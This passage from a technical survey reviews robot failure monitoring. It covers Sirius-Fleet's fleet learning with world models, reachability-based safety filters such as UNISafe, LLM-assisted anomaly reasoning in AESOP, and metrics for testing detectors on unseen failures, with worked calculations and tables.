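*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to robots that perform many tasks. Its system, Sirius-Fleet, uses one world model for all tasks, trained on 20 groups of simulated kitchen tasks or on 50 real tabletop tasks. The world model stays fixed after training. On a task of setting up a coffee mug, its prediction error was less than half that of a model trained on that task alone.

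The new world model predicts future latents from past ones. Unlike the 2023 version, it does not take the robot's planned action as input, which makes it easier to share between tasks and policies. But if the same images could lead to a good or a bad action, the model cannot use the policy's actual choice to predict which will follow.

Each task has its own small failure classifier, trained on the same three labels as before, and its own OOD detector. The OOD detector clusters latents from past attempts and scores each predicted latent by its distance to the nearest cluster centre. Both average their results over many predicted futures, and an alarm from either one calls the operator.

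### A threshold that loosens as the robot improves

A good policy and a poor one need different amounts of supervision, so Sirius-Fleet changes the OOD threshold as the robot improves. The threshold is the distance at percentile $\theta$ of a set of validation latents. The published formula is

$$\theta = 95.2 - 17.7\,e^{-3.2\,p_H}$$

where $p_H$ is the share of operation that involves human intervention. As printed, this gives the opposite of the intended behaviour, because $\theta$ rises with $p_H$ and the detector becomes less sensitive when the robot needs more help. The accompanying graph plots the percentile against the autonomous share, $1 - p_H$. Using $1 - p_H$ in the exponent makes the formula match both the graph and the description in the text.

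| Share of human intervention | Percentile, formula as printed | Percentile, with $1 - p_H$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.5 | 94.5 |
| 20% | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| 50% | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| 80% | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| 100% | 94.5 | 77.5 |

With the corrected formula, 22.5% of the validation latents exceed the threshold for a robot that always needs help, and 5.5% exceed the threshold for a fully autonomous robot. These are shares of individual latents, not of whole attempts.

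The adjustment assumes that a low intervention rate means the policy works well. After the first round, however, the operator watches only when the monitor raises an alarm. If the detectors miss failures, nobody intervenes, $p_H$ falls and the threshold loosens further. Checking a random sample of attempts that raised no alarm would show whether interventions fell because the robot was succeeding or because the monitor was missing failures.

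### Results with and without the operator

The table gives success rates on 12 groups of simulated tasks and 10 real tasks. "Help" means that the operator responds to the monitor's calls.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without help | 27.2% | 35.6% | 40.3% |
| Simulated, with help | – | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Real, without help | 25.0% | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| Real, with help | – | 92.5% | 96.3% |

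By the third round, the success rate with help exceeded 95% both in simulation and on the real robot. The policy's success rate without help rose by 13 points in simulation and 46.5 points on the real robot. In simulation, the policy still failed most attempts without help, so much of its 95.8% success rate with help was due to the operator.

A third measure, the return on human effort, shows how much help this took. It divides the success rate by $1 + H/T$, where $H$ is the amount of human involvement and $T$ is the total number of steps. The score for the fully supervised first round was 0.500, which is what the formula gives if every attempt succeeds and $H$ counts every supervised step. In the third round, the scores were 0.693 in simulation and 0.776 on the real robot. Solving for $H/T$ gives

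$$\frac{0.958}{0.693} - 1 \approx 0.38, \qquad \frac{0.963}{0.776} - 1 \approx 0.24$$

If the scores use averages in this way, a person was still involved in about 38% of the simulated steps and 24% of the real ones. One operator might then manage two or three robots, as long as they did not ask for help at the same time.

### What each detector added in Sirius-Fleet

The Sirius-Fleet study also tested the detectors on attempts that an operator had fully supervised. The table gives the detectors' agreement with the human interventions on five simulated tasks. The last column applies the earlier formula for independent detectors under the "either" rule.

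| Task | OOD detector | Failure classifier | Both detectors in use | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up coffee mug | 85.1% | 87.0% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Move object from counter to cabinet | 43.1% | 56.2% | 73.7% | 75.1% |
| Turn off microwave | 54.9% | 50.0% | 74.5% | 77.5% |
| Turn off tap | 11.3% | 38.8% | 45.0% | 45.7% |
| Open double door | 42.8% | 63.3% | 78.4% | 79.0% |

The combination averages 74.2%, compared with 59.1% for the classifier and 47.4% for the OOD detector. The measured values are close to what independent detectors would give, so the two seem to flag mostly different moments even though they use the same latents.

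The results give less information about unnecessary calls. The paper reports "human intervention overlap accuracy" but does not explain how this measure treats alarms raised when the operator saw no problem. If it counts only the share of interventions that the monitor matched, adding a second detector can never lower it. Both detectors can also be weak on the same task, as in the tap task, where together they matched less than half of the human interventions.

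In one recorded attempt, the operator intervened when the gripper was not aiming at the object, when the robot paused during a grasp, and when the arm was too stiff to bend down. The classifier flagged all three problems, while the OOD detector missed only the pause. A paused robot can look exactly like one in the middle of a good grasp, so a distance between latents may not show that it has stopped for too long. Each detector also raised one unnecessary alarm, and the two came at different moments.

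The table counts interventions on known failures, such as a familiar kind of missed grasp, together with interventions on mistakes that nobody had recorded. It therefore cannot show how much of the OOD detector's contribution came from these unseen failures.

### How an unseen failure becomes a known one

Suppose a cable falls across the fixture in the snap assembly for the first time. The classifier has seen no examples of this, but the scene is far from every cluster of past latents, so the OOD detector alerts the operator. The operator moves the arm around the cable and finishes the job. The system labels the steps before the takeover as a failure and retrains the classifier. After enough such cases, the classifier should recognise a blocked fixture directly, and the policy may learn from the operator's actions how to avoid the cable.

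A single intervention may not be enough. It can provide many frames, but they all show the same cable in nearly the same position, so the classifier may not recognise a thicker cable on the other side. Retrieving stored cases can make one example available sooner, but this has the same problem when the next case looks different.

Retraining also changes the OOD detector. Sirius-Fleet forms its clusters from deployment data collected over all rounds, so that the detector stops requesting help for harmless situations that are no longer new. But this data includes the steps that led to failures. Suppose the OOD threshold is 0.5 and the blocked fixture is 0.9 from the nearest cluster centre. If several recordings of blocked fixtures create a new centre nearby, that distance might fall to 0.1. The detector would then treat the blocked fixture as familiar, and only the classifier could raise an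 alarm.

The next table shows how this could affect later attempts in the same situation.

| First encounter | Label | OOD detector after retraining | Classifier after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, operator takes over | Failure | May stay silent | Should raise an alarm |
| Harmless novelty, operator only watches | Normal | May stay silent | Should stay silent |
| Failure, operator does not notice | Normal | May stay silent | May stay silent |

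The first two rows show the intended result. In the third row, the monitor has learned to accept a failure that its OOD detector might have flagged before retraining.

A classifier could later forget a failure even if a person labelled it correctly. Sirius-Fleet updates each classifier with data from the most recent round, but updates the OOD detector with data from all rounds. If nobody leaves a cable across the fixture in the third round, the classifier's update contains no example of that failure. The classifier may gradually stop recognising a blocked fixture, while the OOD detector still classes it as familiar. Keeping some labelled failures from every round in the classifier's training data would reduce this risk.

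The 2023 monitor avoids part of the problem because its OOD detector uses only expert demonstrations as reference data. Recorded failures are therefore not added to that data, but neither are harmless changes such as a new lamp, so the monitor may alert the operator to the same lamp repeatedly. An engineer could reduce these repeat alerts without making failures look normal by adding only successful deployment data to the clusters and leaving out the steps before each takeover. This requires a reliable way to check which attempts succeeded, especially when no operator was watching.

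### Later approaches to human help

Newer systems have developed individual parts of this design. *ARMADA* (2025) lets several real robots work in parallel and calls a person when its failure detector, FLOAT, raises an alarm. It reports an average detection accuracy of nearly 95% over four tasks. Over several rounds of work and retraining, the robots' success rate increased more than fourfold and the human intervention rate fell by more than half compared with earlier methods that keep a person involved.

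*ASkDAgger* lets the user choose a target for sensitivity (the detection rate), specificity (the share of successes without a false alarm) or the minimum success rate, and adjusts the robot's threshold for asking for help to track that target. A target for the detection rate addresses missed failures more directly than ThriftyDAgger's budget does. When the robot asks for help, it also shows the teacher its planned action, so the teacher can approve a good plan without taking over.

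Like the 2023 monitor, *ReAP* predicts the results of the robot's planned actions. It first trains a visual detector on successful and failed attempts, then trains a second network to predict how a proposed action will change the features that the detector uses. Together, the two networks cover present and future failures. Both depend on features learned from recorded outcomes, so combining them serves a different purpose from adding an OOD detector, which is meant to catch situations outside the recordings.

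Measuring the benefit of help by the success rate with help can overstate it, because that rate includes tasks the robot would have completed alone. *RESCUE* (2026) instead restores the robot and its policy to a saved state and compares the cost of finishing the task under different interventions. By this measure, an alarm is valuable only if acting on it improves the outcome, so a correct warning that comes too late for the operator to save the task has little value.

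## Steering a robot away from known and unseen failures

A robot may topple a stack of blocks before an operator can respond to a call. A safety filter acts immediately. It checks every action the policy proposes and substitutes one from a fallback policy if the proposed action would leave the robot with no way to avoid a failure. It can also check commands from a person controlling the robot remotely.

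### The point of no return

A failure often becomes unavoidable before it happens. Suppose a robot is sliding a mug towards the edge of a table at 3 cm per step and can reduce that speed by at most 1 cm per step with each step. Even with the hardest braking, the mug moves another 3 cm before it stops, 2 cm in the first step and 1 cm in the second. If the mug is 2.5 cm from the edge when braking starts, it will fall whatever the robot does.

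A value function identifies such states. Let $\ell(s)$ be a margin that is negative when the robot has failed and positive otherwise, such as the mug's distance from the edge. If $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the value function $V$ satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\{\, \ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a)) \,\}$$

This equation comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory. The maximum selects the best action at each step, and the minimum keeps the lowest margin reached. So $V(s)$ is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as well as it can from state $s$. At 2.5 cm from the edge, braking gives margins of 2.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the value is −0.5. At 3.5 cm, the value is 0.5, so the robot can still save the mug.

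The filter looks one step ahead and applies the rule

$$a = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{task}}(s) & \text{if } V(f(s, \pi_{\text{task}}(s))) > \delta \\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_{\text{task}}$ is the robot's normal policy and $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the fallback, which picks the action with the highest value. In theory, $\delta$ can be zero. In practice, engineers set it slightly higher to allow for delays and numerical errors.

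### A filter for recorded failures

The equation requires a formula for the margin and a way to predict the effect of each action. Both are hard to write down for a failure such as spilling sweets from an open bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) learns both from recordings. A world model predicts the next latent, and a classifier trained on labelled images gives each latent a positive margin if it looks safe and a negative one if it looks like a failure. Reinforcement learning then approximates the value function by trial and error inside the world model, so the robot does not have to cause more real failures.

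In one simulated task, an arm lifted a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one failed attempt, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen. Across 50 attempts, a red block fell in 20% of attempts with the filter, compared with 36% without it, and the success rate rose from 64% to 80%. A competing filter that limits the estimated risk of failure was very sensitive to its threshold. At one setting, blocks fell in 28% of attempts. A stricter setting lowered this to 22% but left 70% of attempts unfinished.

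To test the filter on a real robot arm, Nakamura and colleagues trained a policy that would fail repeatedly. In its training demonstrations, a person sealed a bag of Skittles from the inside and lifted it by its closed end. With an open bag, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts. The filter reduced this to 4 attempts, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The same filter did not interfere with a policy trained on careful demonstrations.

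The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a table covered with black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder treated the M&M's bags as similar to the old ones, but that the world model had never learned how the M&M's bags move. They acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict.

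### What a world model predicts without data

Seo and colleagues designed their filter, UNISafe, to address this limit. They illustrate the problem with a simulated car and a forbidden rectangle that the car never enters in the training data. When the world model predicts the result of driving into the rectangle, it shows the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions would rate driving into the rectangle as a way to reach safety.

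Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. In another experiment, Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the training data, and the filter then classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. The filter therefore needs to measure where the predictions are unreliable, whether the errors make it too cautious or not cautious enough.

Predicted latents tend to look familiar even when they are wrong, so UNISafe scores the transition, meaning the current latent and the proposed action. It trains five or ten small networks on the same recordings from different random starting weights. Each network predicts the next latent as a bell-shaped distribution with its own mean and variance. The networks' predictions tend to differ where there is no training data, as with ThriftyDAgger's policies.

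Some disagreement is harmless, because contact between objects is partly random and the networks' means may differ a little in any case. The score corrects for this:

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $H$ is a form of entropy. The first term is the spread of all the predictions pooled together, and the second is the average spread of the individual predictions. For two networks that predict a single number with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and with means a distance $\Delta$ apart, the version of entropy in UNISafe gives

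$$u = -\ln \frac{1 + e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}}{2}$$

If the means are 4 apart and the variance is 1, $u$ is 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If the variance is 100, the same gap gives only 0.02, because both networks predict a wide range of outcomes.

### One margin for known and unseen failures

UNISafe treats a transition as a failure if the classifier recognises a known failure or if $u$ exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. The combined margin is

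$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\, \ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon - u) \,\}$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the classifier's margin and $\kappa$ is a positive constant that puts the two terms on a common scale. The table uses invented values with $\kappa = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1.0$.

| Classifier margin | $u$ | $\kappa(\varepsilon - u)$ | Combined margin | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Safe and familiar |
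| 0.4 | 1.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | OOD |
| −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | Known failure |
| −0.2 | 1.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | Both |

In the second row, the classifier accepts the action, but the filter rejects it because the networks disagree about the result.

Taking the minimum amounts to the "either" rule, but the combined margin also enters the reachability equation. The filter can therefore reject a familiar action because of where it leads. For example, it can reject a small, familiar push on a Jenga block if every possible next move would either topple the tower or have an unpredictable result. An ordinary OOD alarm would come one move later, when no good option was left.

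Seo and colleagues describe their implementation as using a constant margin of $-\kappa$ whenever $u$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. The second row would then be −1 instead of −0.3. The decision would be the same, but a constant penalty doesn't distinguish slightly unfamiliar actions from extremely unfamiliar ones, which could matter if the fallback policy has only unfamiliar actions to choose from.

If the fallback action itself scores above $\varepsilon$, the robot halts and a person has to step in. In a Jenga demonstration, changing the target block's colour did not cause a halt, but larger visual changes did. Some harmless changes therefore don't trigger a halt, as long as the networks' predictions still agree.

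Seo and colleagues set the threshold $\varepsilon$ using conformal prediction. For Jenga, they used 30 held-out recordings and aimed for a 90% chance that at least 90% of the transitions in a new familiar recording would score below $\varepsilon$. This guarantee covers only the recognition of familiar transitions. They describe it as applying to one component, not the whole system.

### Failures missing from the training data

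One test on the simulated car left all failures out of the training data. The car failed if it strayed more than 0.6 m to either side of a central line, and it never did so in the 1,000 training runs. Seo and colleagues could calculate exactly which states were unsafe, so they checked the value function against those results. They also measured how often the fallback policy kept the car safe. The alternatives in the table differ from their method only in the uncertainty score.

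| Score | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised | Runs kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe's disagreement score | 95% | 93% | 97% |
| Variance of the networks' means | 97% | 89% | 94% |
| Density of latent and action | 88% | 98% | 77% |
| Density of latent alone | 56% | 99% | 64% |

The last row confirms that predicted latents can look familiar even when they are wrong. Raising the threshold $\varepsilon$ by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognised from 95% to 44%.

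This is direct evidence that the method can avoid unrecorded failures, but the test favoured the method. The recordings covered the safe area and stopped at its edge, so the unfamiliar places were almost the same as the dangerous ones.

In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data was 1,000 expert runs that stayed out of danger and 50 random runs, some of which hit the obstacle. A filter that used only known failures, like that of Nakamura and colleagues, classed 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe kept the car safe 82% of the time and the other filter 63%. Over about 10,000 starting positions, most of them easier, UNISafe kept it safe 97% of the time and the other filter 98%, so UNISafe's advantage was limited to the difficult cases.

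The advantage also depended on the amount of data. With 10 random runs, balanced accuracy was 0.93 for UNISafe and 0.79 for the filter without OOD detection. With 500 random runs, both reached 0.97.

The obstacle test also relied on information that a real robot would lack. A car that swerved to avoid the obstacle could leave the mapped area and enter surroundings that were unfamiliar but harmless. The filter would have penalised these successful escapes, so Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the OOD penalty outside the mapped area.

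### Stacked blocks and a Jenga tower

In the next simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table covers 1,000 random starting positions. An attempt is unfinished if time ran out before it succeeded or failed.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
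| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, variance of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter for known failures and the one trained on successes did about equally well. UNISafe covers both known failures and OOD transitions, and it had clearly fewer failures than either filter. This supports combining failure classification with OOD detection, although the filter trained on successes had only half as many training recordings as the others. Seo and colleagues report that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but the variant in the last row had a slightly lower one. That variant also left far more attempts unfinished.

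UNISafe prevented more failures than the filter for known failures, mostly by making the robot more cautious. It cut the failure rate by 10 percentage points but raised the success rate by only 4, and it replaced about five times as many actions. With a different policy, trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations, UNISafe reduced failures from 44% to 15% but left 28% of attempts unfinished. The filter for known failures increased that policy's failures to 51%.

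Seo and colleagues also changed the blocks' size, weight and friction. The original policy then failed 52% of the time without a filter, 49% with the filter for known failures and 22% with UNISafe. The OOD detector was therefore most useful when the physics changed, much as one would expect from the M&M's bags. However, the training data already included falling blocks, so this was a known kind of failure in new circumstances.

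The hardware test used a Franka arm and a Jenga tower. The training data contained 480 successful attempts, 90 collapses and 150 recordings of random movement without contact. Seo and colleagues then replayed the actions from 50 failed attempts and let each filter override them. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter for known failures. The known-failure filter had a higher threshold $\delta$, 0.2 instead of 0.05, which makes it intervene sooner, so the thresholds don't explain why UNISafe did better.

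A replay continues with the recorded movements regardless of the filter's changes, so this test measures whether the tower stands but not whether the robot can finish its turn. The test also used only one arrangement of blocks. UNISafe can detect a different arrangement as OOD, but Seo and colleagues say it cannot reliably filter actions in that case.

### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

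Networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that entered a slippery zone and travelled 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement score stayed low everywhere, including inside the zone, and UNISafe was among the filters that let the car hit an obstacle. The score measures how much the networks' predictions of an action's result differ, so it can stay low when they all predict a result that was correct before the road changed.

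Cao and Bansal instead use the world model's prediction error. Recent errors determine a radius $q$ around the next predicted latent $\hat z_{t+1}$, and the filter uses the worst value inside it:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1} \rVert \le q} V(z)$$

If the predicted latent has a value of 0.3, for example, but a latent within the radius has a value of −0.1, the filter chooses the fallback action. While predictions are accurate, the radius stays small and the filter rarely intervenes. In the slippery zone, prediction errors grew, the radius expanded, and the filter steered the car away in time.

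After every step, the filter adjusts a target error rate, which changes the radius. If the last error was larger than the radius, the next radius tends to increase; otherwise it can shrink. An upper limit, set from earlier recordings, keeps the filter from including latents that make no physical sense. The radius starts at this limit, so the filter is most cautious early on, when it has little data.

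Prediction error is evidence about the real world, but it can be measured only after the robot has acted. Disagreement between networks can be measured beforehand, which matters if a single wrong move can topple a tower. Using both scores could help, since each covers a case that the other misses.

### Safe actions that a filter has to refuse

Some of a safety filter's unnecessary refusals come from the world model's latent. If the model compresses a safe situation and a dangerous one into nearly the same latent, a filter that reads only the latent can hardly accept one and refuse the other. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this by grouping similar latents and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. If 120 of 1,000 safe transitions lie in such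 cells, the overlap is 12%, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 12% of safe transitions to stop every recorded dangerous one.

One study compared three ways to use safety labels in a navigation task where a ball had to get past a block: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, helping to train the world model itself, and training a separate encoder that reads the camera images directly. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. With the same limit on missed hazards, its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the ball reach the most goals. UNISafe uses labels to train the world model itself, so a separate encoder might reduce its unnecessary caution about known failures. It would not help with situations that are unfamiliar but harmless, because those have no labels.

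### A fast alarm and a slower judgement

UNISafe avoids unfamiliar transitions whether or not they are dangerous. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system in which a fast detector flags anything unusual and a large language model then assesses whether it is dangerous. While the model does this, the robot keeps its escape routes open.

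On a delivery drone, the system works as follows:

1. An object detector turns the camera image into a short description of what is visible and where.
2. A small language model converts the description into a vector, and the detector compares it with stored vectors from normal flights. If nothing similar is on file, the detector raises an alarm.
3. A larger language model receives the description and a list of options, such as continuing or landing in a nearby field.
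4. Until the answer arrives, a planner keeps every listed fallback feasible.

The planner computes one trajectory to the goal and one to each recovery region. The recovery trajectories must be identical for the first $K$ steps, where $K$ is the most steps the language model may take to respond. When the alarm goes off, the drone follows this shared part, so it can still choose any of the options when the model responds. In practice, this makes the drone slow down.

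Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone reaches the chosen region within a fixed time of the alarm. The proof assumes that the planner's model of the drone is accurate, that at least one fallback is feasible at the start and that the language model's answer arrives within $K$ steps. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the chosen region every time, compared with 23% for an earlier planner that ignored the delay and 15% for one that looked for an escape only after the danger was confirmed. These figures don't measure whether the language model chose the right region.

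The time limit is the main weakness. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds, but in the group's measurements GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average when it reasoned before answering. GPT-3.5, which the group used on the real drone, took 3.1 seconds. A longer limit restores the guarantee only if the drone can keep its fallback options available for that long. A drone can do this by hovering, but a robot holding a tilting bag of sweets may have no safe way to wait.

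*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that reduces the delay by using large models to do the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. The models identify fallback goals and regions to avoid, so FORTRESS can generate a plan quickly when an alarm occurs.

The slower judgement helps the robot avoid reacting to things that are unfamiliar but harmless. In a hardware demonstration, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast detector, but the language model correctly let the drone land as planned. When another drone occupied the landing spot, the model chose a different one. In a larger test using written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 with reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

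In the earlier example of 1,000 missions, a perfect OOD detector raised alarms on 10 unseen failures and 50 harmless novelties. If the same rates applied, the language model would stop about 9 of the 10 failures and interrupt 5 of the 50 harmless missions. The rates would probably be worse with real cameras, because the written descriptions contained no errors in recognising objects.

How the fast detector represents a scene also affects how many harmless novelties it sends to the language model. In a driving simulator, a detector that compared image vectors raised false alarms on 5% of normal scenes. When its stored examples came only from other routes, the rate rose to 57% because the streets looked unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues found that such changes in appearance did not affect descriptions of the objects in a scene.

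AESOP has no classifier trained on recorded failures, so it can miss a known failure that looks normal. It also relies on something in the scene looking unusual to raise an alarm, whereas UNISafe can reject an unusual action in an ordinary scene. A robot could use a filter like UNISafe for contact with objects, where a mistake happens in a fraction of a second, and a language model for unfamiliar objects that it detects from a distance.

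## Testing a detector on failures it has never met

To measure how well a monitor detects a new kind of failure, researchers have to withhold one kind from its training and keep the robot, cameras and task the same.

### Holding out one kind of failure at a time

Suppose that engineers have 30 recordings each of wedged, misplaced and cracked parts in the snap assembly. A sound test would work as follows:

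1. Sort the failures into kinds before computing any scores, and group close relatives together. If a classifier has learned from parts wedged on the left, parts wedged on the right are not a new kind.
2. Set aside every recording of one kind, such as the cracked parts.
3. Train the classifier, the OOD detector and any world model on the remaining recordings.
4. Set the thresholds, and choose the score, the smoothing and the rule for joining alarms, without looking at the held-out kind.
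5. Run the finished monitor on the held-out failures, and on new successes, new examples of the known failures and harmless novelties.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the next kind.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. Ho and colleagues trained neither of their models on glare, shadow or blur, but they used results on those videos to judge which threshold was best, so the unseen cases still influenced the monitor.

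This kind of test has a precedent in image recognition. Guérin and colleagues describe a monitor called Outside-the-Box, whose developers left some image classes out of training and used them as the unfamiliar inputs in the test.

The next table gives invented results for the snap assembly. Each cell shows how many of the 30 failures raised an alarm.

| Kind of failure | Classifier, kind in training | Classifier, kind held out | OOD detector, kind held out | Either, kind held out |
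|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedged | 28 | 18 | 24 | 27 |
| Misplaced | 29 | 21 | 27 | 29 |
| Cracked | 24 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

The classifier catches 81 of the 90 failures when it has been trained on their kind and 42 when it has not. Adding the OOD detector raises the 42 to 64, or 71%. But the two together catch only 8 of the cracked parts, which the average does not show. A report on such a test should therefore give the result for every kind of failure.

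### Harmless novelty and silent alarms

The test also needs unfamiliar situations in which the robot succeeds. The table compares two hypothetical detectors by the share of attempts on which they raise an alarm in each of the four cases.

| Case | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar success | 5% | 5% |
| Harmless novelty | 85% | 20% |
| Known failure | 92% | 92% |
| Unseen failure | 88% | 70% |

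Detector A looks better only if we leave out the row for harmless novelty, which shows that A flags unfamiliar situations almost regardless of how they end. Detector B misses more unseen failures but is much better at telling them from harmless changes.

An experimenter cannot always tell in advance which changes are harmless. A new lamp may make one attempt fail and leave the next unaffected. The experimenter can instead introduce the change, let the robot finish each attempt, and sort the attempts by outcome. During this test the monitor should record its alarms without stopping the robot, because nobody knows whether a stopped attempt would have succeeded. Where a failure could injure somebody or break the robot, a person still has to intervene, and it remains uncertain whether those attempts would have succeeded.

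### Scoring alarms against failures

Some researchers grade a detector by whether it recognises unfamiliar input. Guérin and colleagues tested how useful this measure is by simulating a perfect OOD detector, one that rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. They paired two image-recognition networks with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed objects the network had no label for, and others contained altered versions of familiar images, including some designed to fool the network.

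They then counted how many of the networks' mistakes this perfect detector caught. Even with unfamiliar objects, the median share caught was below 93%, so in at least half of those experiments the detector missed more than 7% of the mistakes. All of the missed mistakes were on familiar images. The detector did worse on altered images, and it also rejected many of them that the network had classified correctly.

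The scoring criterion also affected comparisons between six real monitors. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of the networks' mistakes, but this was not apparent when Guérin and colleagues scored the monitors on recognising unfamiliar input. This result supports their proposal to judge monitors by the errors they catch. They also recommend including unfamiliar examples in the test.

Their evidence comes from single images. For a robot, the equivalent of a network's mistake is a failed attempt or an action that would have caused one.

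Success and failure may still be too few categories. *Robometer* (2026), which presents a model for rating robot attempts, labels each test attempt as a failure, suboptimal or a success, and compares these labels with the model's verdict of success or failure. The suboptimal label shows how a monitor judges slow or clumsy attempts. In that test, the general-purpose model GPT-5-mini raised few false alarms, but it judged most failed and suboptimal attempts to be successes.

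### What each measure can hide

No single number describes a monitor fully. The table lists the common measures and what each can conceal.

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of failures that raise an alarm | Poor results on unseen failures, if most failures are known |
| False alarm rate | Share of successes that raise an alarm | Constant alarms on harmless novelties, if most successes are familiar |
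| Precision | Share of alarms that are real failures | Missed failures |
| Time to detection | Time until the alarm in a failed attempt | Missed failures, and alarms too late to help |
| Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a failure outscores a success | Whether any usable threshold exists |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | Trade-off between precision and detection rate over all thresholds | Late alarms |
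| Return on human effort | Success rate divided by a measure of human involvement | How many attempts still fail |

The mix of attempts strongly affects the false alarm rate. Suppose a monitor raises alarms on 5% of familiar successes and 90% of harmless novelties. With 900 familiar successes and 50 harmless novelties, its overall false alarm rate is 9.5%. If the robot moves to a new building and the mix changes to 750 and 200, the same monitor's rate rises to 23%.

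A metric such as the area under the ROC curve doesn't require a threshold, but an engineer still has to choose one before using the monitor. For example, two monitors might be tested on 20 failures and 980 successes. The first scores 18 failures higher than every success and the other two lower than every success. The second scores every failure higher than 90% of the successes and lower than the other 10%. Both have an area of 0.90, but the first can catch 18 failures without a false alarm, while the second has to raise 98 false alarms to catch any.

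Average time to detection has a different flaw, since it usually covers only the failures that the monitor caught. A monitor that catches 5 of 20 failures after 2 seconds each looks faster than one that catches 18 after 4 seconds each. Seligmann and colleagues correct for this with a penalised detection time. They scale each attempt to run from 0 to 1 and define, for a failed attempt $e$ and a threshold $\tau$,

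$$\mathrm{PDT}_e(\tau) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if the score first reaches } \tau \text{ at time } t \\ 1 & \text{if it never does} \end{cases}$$

If a monitor catches three failures at times 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and misses a fourth, the miss counts as 1 and the average is 0.55, compared with 0.40 for the three detections alone. A monitor could get a perfect average by raising an alarm at the start of every attempt, so Seligmann and colleagues plot the average against precision over many thresholds and report the area under the curve. A smaller area is better.

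Monitors can rank differently on penalised detection time than on area under the precision–recall curve. In simulated tests of the policy X-VLA, STAC separated failures from successes almost perfectly, with an area of 1.00 against 0.94 for the combined VLA-FAIL monitor. But STAC detected failures later, with a penalised detection time of 0.31 against 0.18 for VLA-FAIL.

The new measure does not require anyone to mark the moment of failure, a task that Seligmann and colleagues consider laborious and fundamentally arbitrary when a robot may retry. Without that mark, the measure cannot show whether an alarm came before the failure was unavoidable. An alarm at 0.6 may be early enough to save a folded towel but too late for a mug already sliding off a table.

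Very different systems can get the same score on return on human effort, the metric the Sirius-Fleet study used. A success rate of 95% with a person involved in 25% of steps gives 0.95/1.25 = 0.76. A success rate of 85% with a person involved in 12% of steps also gives about 0.76, although three times as many attempts fail.

### When failures are rare

Test sets usually contain many failures, because researchers need them to measure detection. A working robot may fail much less often. If a share $\pi$ of missions fail, and the monitor has a detection rate $d$ and a false alarm rate $f$, then

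$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies this to a monitor with a detection rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.10.

| Failures in 1,000 missions | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 0.9% |

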